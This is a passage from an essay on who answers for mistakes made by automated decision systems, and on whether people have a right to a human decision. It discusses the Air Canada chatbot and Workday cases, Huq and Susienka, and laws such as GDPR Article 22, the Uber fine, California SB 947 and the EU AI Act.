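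This arrangement fails for a machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to office traffic and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses an expensive meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted the delay, because the lift has changed its own settings since it was installed. The lift also learns by trial and error, so it will make some errors however good its engineers are. Matthias thinks it unrealistic to give up such machines, so he concludes that society is left with a responsibility gap.

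Although nobody could have predicted a particular mistake, as Matthias shows, people can still answer for accepting the risk of mistakes. Another of his examples is a program that looks for lung cancer cells, for use where there is no experienced pathologist. Its designers made false negatives very unlikely and took much less care to avoid false positives. They can't know which healthy patients it will frighten, but they chose that balance of errors and can be asked to defend it. Matthias concedes in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling adaptive lifts without properly advertising the dangers. By the same reasoning, a benefits office is responsible for using a program that it knows will wrongly stop some payments.

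Matthias mostly discusses moral and legal responsibility together, although the law often makes people pay for harm they could not have prevented. An employer usually has to pay for an employee's negligence at work, however carefully it chose and supervised him. Legislators could make offices liable for their programs in the same way. The claimant would then get her money even if everyone had been careful and nobody was to blame.

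More often, too many people share the blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the problem of many hands and illustrates it with the Therac-25, the radiation machine that Kuflik discussed. It gave six patients massive overdoses, which contributed to three deaths. Investigators found software errors, inadequate testing, exaggerated claims of reliability and poor follow-up of accident reports, but they could not easily blame any one person. Neither the Therac-25 nor Robodebt used machine learning, and anyone in the department could have read Robodebt's averaging rule. A victim who can sue the whole organization doesn't have to work out which employee did what.

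Matthias later told The Irish Times (2023) that to close the gap, society has to take on the biggest technology companies and wealthy people "who can afford to ignore every rule". This is a different problem from the one in his paper, because a court may know who is responsible and still struggle to hold them accountable.

### Air Canada and Workday

Two North American cases have tested whether a company can avoid responsibility for what its software does. In November 2022, just after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt used a chatbot on Air Canada's website while booking a flight. The chatbot suggested that he could apply for a reduced bereavement fare afterwards, which the airline's policy did not allow. When Moffatt brought a claim, Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot had said. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal understood the airline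 to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission".

The tribunal held that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to ensure its chatbot was accurate, and awarded damages of $650.88, according to Mondaq's *Airline ordered to compensate a BC man*. It did not ask whether the airline could have predicted that particular answer, so Matthias's responsibility gap did not arise. But this was a small claim about wrong information, and the ruling does not bind other courts. Under a reasonable-care standard, a customer would also get nothing if the company had tested its chatbot thoroughly and it still gave a wrong answer.

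Derek Mobley sued Workday, an American software company. He had applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that screened applicants with Workday's software, and every one rejected him. He alleges that the software discriminated against him because he is black, over 40 and disabled. Workday says that its software only evaluates qualifications and that employers make the decisions.

In July 2024 the US District Court for the Northern District of California let part of *Mobley v. Workday* go ahead. American discrimination laws count "any agent of" an employer as an employer, and Judge Rita Lin wrote that employers cannot escape liability by delegating functions such as hiring to a third party (JD Supra, *OFCCP Week In Review*, 2024). She found it plausible that customers had delegated the rejection of applicants to Workday. Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to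 Proceed* notes that this finding depended heavily on how automated the software was and how much authority it had to decide. A supplier's liability may therefore grow as it takes over more of the decision.

On 22 June 2026 Lin allowed claims by Mobley and three others under California's employment discrimination law. She dismissed their racial discrimination claim and the claims that treated Workday as a direct employer, according to Bloomberg Law's *Workday Loses Bid to Toss AI Discrimination Suit in California*. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminated against anyone, and the applicants will have trouble proving it because they can't see how the program treated them. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, report that Workday can keep its bias-testing data from them because its lawyers selected the data and used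 the results in their work.

Montgomery (2026), in *Assigning Responsibility When AI Discriminates Against Job Applicants*, points out that Air Canada attributed the mistake to its software, while Workday attributes the rejections to people. She thinks institutions choose whichever account relieves them of responsibility for the decision. That may be too cynical about Workday, since some employers probably do read the applications, and a supplier shouldn't have to answer for decisions it did not influence. But she is right that a computer's inability to bear responsibility is a reason to assign it to people. The designers, buyers and managers of a program all made choices that a court can examine.

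### Reasons to want a human decision

An office that compensates people for all its mistakes might still owe them something more. In *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), the philosopher Christine Susienka argues that handing some high-stakes decisions to AI can degrade human dignity even when the AI reaches the same conclusions as human experts. She holds that a person sentenced to life in prison, or denied coverage for a life-saving treatment, deserves a decision from someone who appreciates what it means for that person's life. She calls this appreciation bearing the moral weight of the decision, and considers it part of the respect that people owe one another as people.

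Susienka limits the claim to relationships that already involve duties, such as a judge's to a defendant or a doctor's to a patient. She sets aside driverless cars and weapons, where a person often has no time to take over. Her argument resembles Weizenbaum's, but she adds that people who hand over such decisions also harm themselves, because they stop exercising moral judgment and taking responsibility for their society.

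A person's signature doesn't guarantee this respect, since an official with nine minutes for each file may never think about what the decision means to the claimant. Human decisions can also be less accurate. Suppose a program would wrongly stop the payments of 10 in every 1,000 honest claimants, and officials would wrongly stop 30. With officials deciding every case, 20 more people would lose their money, and many of them would presumably have preferred the money to a human decision. An office could reduce this conflict by letting claimants choose between the program and an official, but Susienka might object that a claimant shouldn't have to ask for respect.

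People also want reasons they can dispute. If an official tells a claimant that she failed to declare a second job, she can reply that the job belonged to someone with the same name. This supports a right to an explanation and an answer more strongly than a right to a human decision-maker, because a program might give a clear reason and an official might give a vague one. *A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) retells the story of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The mistake came to light only because one conscientious person looked into it. Taylor needed someone to check the facts, but that person did not have to make the original decision.

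The argument from mercy is different, because a claimant who asks for mercy may accept that the rule counts against her. The bereaved woman who left her post unopened did miss the deadline, but she wants an exception, and a program that applies the rule perfectly will not make one. Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue that judging people involves emotional and moral considerations that algorithms are not yet ready to handle and may never be. They also warn that automation favours facts that can be put into numbers, which can change the decision. An official may show mercy mainly to people who remind her of herself. But an office that abolishes mercy will treat some people harshly because nobody foresaw their circumstances when drafting the rule.

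### Huq's case against the right

Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, argues against a right to a human decision, though Susienka cites him as an advocate of one. Huq considers only decisions that machines could plausibly make, which are those that offices make in large numbers and have enough past data on. In his view, these include welfare claims, hiring and predictions about bail, but leave out much of what courts decide at trial.

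Huq replies to four kinds of argument for the right. He rejects the argument from accuracy because, on tasks that people and machines can both do, machines will often make fewer errors of both kinds. Unequal errors between groups are a serious worry, but returning decisions to less accurate people does not remove that inequality.

He also doubts that people have a strong interest in taking part in a decision for its own sake. Most American defendants take part in their trials through a lawyer, and those who represent themselves must follow formal rules they may not understand. An untrained defendant can find a court as baffling as an algorithm. This argument is a weak reply to someone who thinks courts should also explain themselves better.

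Huq gives a more careful answer to the complaint that programs judge people by statistics about others. Suppose the state punished a woman because 90% of people like her had broken a rule. It would have punished her whether or not she had broken it, so the punishment would give her no reason to obey. Huq accepts that punishment on such evidence deters nobody, but says deterrence is the state's interest, not hers. He adds that officials also rely on generalizations. His reply seems incomplete, because she also has an interest in being able to avoid punishment by behaving well. But he is right that most official uses of these programs predict behaviour rather than establish guilt.

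Finally, Huq considers how requiring a human decision might affect society: it might slow the use of lethal drones, counter excessive trust in machines (automation bias), or limit the power that large organizations gain from data. He thinks individual rights are a poor tool for these purposes, since scattered people rarely use them well enough to restrain a government or a large company. Frequent audits would protect better against automation bias. In 2020 he saw no strong evidence of that bias with machine learning, but that view is harder to defend now.

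A right to a human decision can also stop people from using a better method. Huq gives the example of Flint, Michigan, which in 2018 gave up a highly effective program for finding defective water pipes under pressure from residents. The people who took over found defective pipes at a much lower rate. The case illustrates the harm of distrusting a program, but it is a poor test of the right because nobody's dignity depends on who chooses where to dig.

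Huq tentatively proposes a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision" in place of a right to a human one. Besides being calibrated in the statistical sense, the machine must not rely on flawed training data and must meet the industry's common standards of performance. It should also respect due process, privacy and equality. Relying on industry standards is a weakness if the whole industry performs badly. But the proposed right directs attention to how the program treats everyone, which a person who appeals against one decision can seldom discover.

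Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong?* adds that individual appeals can increase the number of errors. If a program marks exams, and mainly wealthy parents challenge low grades that their children deserved, sympathetic examiners may replace correct grades with wrong ones. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* (2024), a review of Huq's later work, summarizes the aim as "better machines rather than their substitution with humans". Taken further, the same reasoning could oblige an office to automate if its officials made many more mistakes than an available program.

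Huq also suggests that a machine might protect dignity. People on welfare often feel ashamed of claiming it, and some might find it easier to answer a program's questions than an official's.

Huq's most important concession is that machines are not suited to decisions with an ethical element. This rules out more automated decisions than he seems to expect. For example, a benefits office may have to decide whether a grieving claimant had a "good reason" for missing a deadline, which depends partly on what people can reasonably demand of someone in mourning. Defenders of human decisions could accept most of Huq's argument and still keep such cases for officials, while letting a program check whether a form arrived.

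### Article 22 and the credit scores

The best-known legal version of the right is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, which has applied since May 2018. It gives people the "right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Huq read this as a right to opt out. The EU's Court of Justice has since treated it as a prohibition, so a company can break it even if nobody objects.

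An organization may still automate a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person explicitly consents, or if EU or national law authorizes it with suitable safeguards. In the first two cases, the person must at least be able to give her own view, contest the decision and get a human to intervene. Article 22 does not expressly require the same where a law authorizes the decision. A member state's parliament could therefore let a benefits office suspend payments automatically, as New Zealand's has done, if it provided other suitable safeguards.

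In December 2023, the Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had scored a woman whom a lender then refused a loan. The ruling closed a loophole, because if the score were merely information, SCHUFA would have made no decision and the lender could say that its own staff had made one. The argument against Workday is similar, since in both cases the company that produces the assessment says that its customer decides.

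In February 2025 the court ruled in a case involving the credit assessment company Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused someone a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of how a program used their data to reach the result. Handing over a complicated formula is not enough, but saying how different data would have changed the outcome may help. A company that claims its method is a trade secret must show the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

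This ruling helps people contest a decision, but it could be hard to comply with when using newer programs. According to a comparison of automated-decision laws on Mondaq, a site that publishes law firms' articles, the Dutch data protection authority suggested in a draft in April 2026 that it may be practically impossible to make lawful automated decisions with an opaque language model. That may go too far if a company only has to say what would have changed the result, since it can test this by altering the inputs. But a claimant who learns that a different address would have saved her benefit still doesn't know why the address mattered.

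In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 of the GDPR so that a company could rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision. This would end a long argument over the word "necessary" and make automation easier to justify, though people could still ask for human intervention.

### The Uber fine

In August 2026 the Dutch authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for breaking Article 22. According to *Automated decisions* (2026) by CNIL, the French regulator that worked on the case, the case began with a 2020 complaint on behalf of more than 170 drivers. Uber's system had temporarily blocked drivers suspected of fraud, such as taking needless detours to raise the fare. The regulators found that it had also blocked drivers with low customer ratings, some of them permanently. No person was involved in the blocking, and blocked drivers could not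 earn money from the platform.

In *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, Sterling quotes the authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier: "A computer should not make decisions on its own that have (such) major consequences." Uber disputes part of the account, saying that it never automated permanent deactivations, that its suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and that it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That number is relevant to whether the fine is proportionate, but it leaves out drivers Uber suspended temporarily, and a week without income can be serious for someone who lives on fares.

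Uber has appealed, according to Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026), and courts often reduce or reverse such fines. If the authority is right that the suspensions lacked human involvement, Uber broke Article 22 even if every suspended driver was cheating.

### Britain and South Africa

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since loosened the rule. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, organizations can make most significant automated decisions if they have any ordinary legal basis for using the data, including their own legitimate interests. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records. Organizations must also tell people about the decisions and let them make their case, contest the result and get a human to review it. Mills & Reeve warn that Uber's process might not have been legal in Britain either.

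The British law no longer assumes that a person should normally make significant decisions, and relies instead on people's ability to object afterwards. This brings it closer to Huq's position, but it doesn't require, as he does, that the machine be good. It also helps only those who object, and the nursing-home dispute suggests that very few people may do so.

Section 71 of South Africa's privacy law resembles Article 22, but covers only decisions based on a profile of someone, for example of their creditworthiness or performance at work. The Legal 500's *Why POPIA's Section 71 Matters For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that a contract or another law can permit such decisions. The required safeguards include a chance to make representations and enough information about the program's logic to do so. The section does not expressly require a person to make a new decision.

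South Africa's most important case on automated benefits was decided on constitutional grounds. The government introduced the Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020 for people with no income, and later paid R370 a month, about $23. According to the legal scholar Mark Gaffley, regulations from April 2022 required people to apply online and often treated as final the decision of a program that checked bank accounts and government databases. The number of people receiving the grant fell from 16 million to 5.6 million by 2022, although the government had estimated the target group at about 18.3 million.

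The fall does not show how many people the program wrongly rejected, since some people may have found work or other support. But errors were to be expected, because a deposit could be a loan or money held for a relative, and many of the database records were out of date. Like Robodebt's averaging, treating every deposit as income was a mistake that could affect millions of people in the same way. People had to appeal online too.

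In January 2025 the High Court declared several of the regulations invalid, including those that authorized the bank and database checks. It found that the online-only process affected the rights to equality and social security. The government has appealed to the Supreme Court of Appeal. The campaigners had argued that the state was irrationally and unfairly denying people money they were entitled to. The dispute was therefore mainly about whom the system excluded, and having a person approve each rejection would not have resolved it.

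### California, Colorado and the AI Act

American courts and legislators have also begun to set limits. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court held that judges may not use a risk score as the determinative factor in deciding whether an offender can live safely under supervision in the community. They may still consult the score, but the ruling leaves open how much weight they may give it.

On 30 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses" Act, which will bar employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone from 1 July 2027. The National Law Review reports that a person must check the system's output against other information, such as personnel records, and that employers may not use a system whose output a reviewer cannot independently verify. Employees must also be told that a system played a part, and can ask for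 a description of the data about them that it used.

The duty to corroborate is stronger than a duty to review. A manager who only reads a low productivity score and agrees with it has not corroborated it. If she checks the employee's records, she may find that he was on sick leave. The law therefore gives reviewers information beyond the program's output, but an employer that dismisses hundreds of people at once may not give reviewers enough time to use it.

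Colorado's SB 26-189, which replaced the state's earlier AI law, covers systems that "materially influence" an important decision, in areas including employment, even if a person independently reviews the output. Article 22 mainly covers programs that act unless vetoed or act alone (the last two rows of the earlier table of degrees of delegation), and decisions that a person approves only as a formality. Colorado's law can also cover a program that only recommends. Its legislators seem to accept that people have an interest in knowing what influenced a decision, whoever signed it. But the law excludes some fraud prevention, one of the uses where a wrong decision can do the most harm.

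Regulators have to decide what counts as genuine human review. According to Mondaq's comparison, a reviewer who never departs from the system's recommendations may be rubber-stamping them. This test is sensible, but a reviewer who overruled the system at random would also pass it.

The EU's AI Act goes further than Article 22 by requiring oversight even where a person formally makes the final decision. This requirement applies to high-risk systems, including many used in hiring, credit and public benefits. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand, disregard and reverse its output. The EU postponed these duties, and the National Law Review reports that they will apply to such systems from 2 December 2027.

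The Act also requires that overseers be able to stay aware of automation bias, but experiments have found that instructions alone do not prevent it. Green's objection to human oversight policies therefore applies here too, because a company could train its reviewers and document their work without showing that they catch errors.

### What the triggers leave out

| Rule | Decisions it covers | Program's role | Effect of genuine human review |
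|---|---|---|---|
| Article 22 GDPR | Legal or similarly significant effects | Decides alone | Takes the decision outside the rule |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act | Legal or similarly significant effects | Decides alone | Takes the decision outside the special safeguards |
| South Africa, section 71 | Legal or substantial effects | Decides alone, using a profile | Takes the decision outside the rule |
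| California, SB 947 | Discipline and dismissal | Employer would rely on it alone | Makes the decision lawful if the reviewer corroborates it |
| Colorado, SB 26-189 | Important decisions in listed areas | Materially influences the decision | Does not remove the system from the law |
| EU AI Act | Listed high-risk uses | May only assist a person | Required in any case |

All six rules depend on the stakes, and most also depend on how far the program has replaced a person. A chance to appeal is usually a condition for automating a decision. Under California's separate privacy regulations, a business may not have to let people opt out of an automated decision if they can appeal it to a person with real authority.

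The rules also reflect different arguments. Article 22 comes closest to Susienka's view, since it treats a significant decision made without a person as wrong in itself unless an exception applies. The British Act and section 71 put more weight on the chance to reply, and the AI Act mainly treats people as a protection against harmful mistakes. All of them make little provision for mercy. None obliges an office to allow exceptions, so a reviewer with the authority to correct the program may still have to apply the same deadline to the bereaved claimant.

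None of the triggers in the table depends on accuracy. The AI Act requires suitable accuracy only of systems it already classes as high-risk, and even a very accurate one still needs human oversight. California's privacy regulations come a little closer to making accuracy a trigger. They let some employers use a hiring program without offering applicants an opt-out, but only if the program works for its purpose and does not discriminate.

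Legislators have good reasons not to make a law's application depend on how accurate a program is. An office can tell before it starts whether a program will act alone, but it may need months of checking to learn how often the program is wrong. It would also have an incentive to define errors in a way that made the program look accurate. But a law that ignores accuracy can place stricter requirements on the more accurate process. An office must satisfy Article 22 if its program acts alone and wrongly stops 1% of honest claimants' payments, but not if it adds an official who considers each case properly and wrongly stops 3%.
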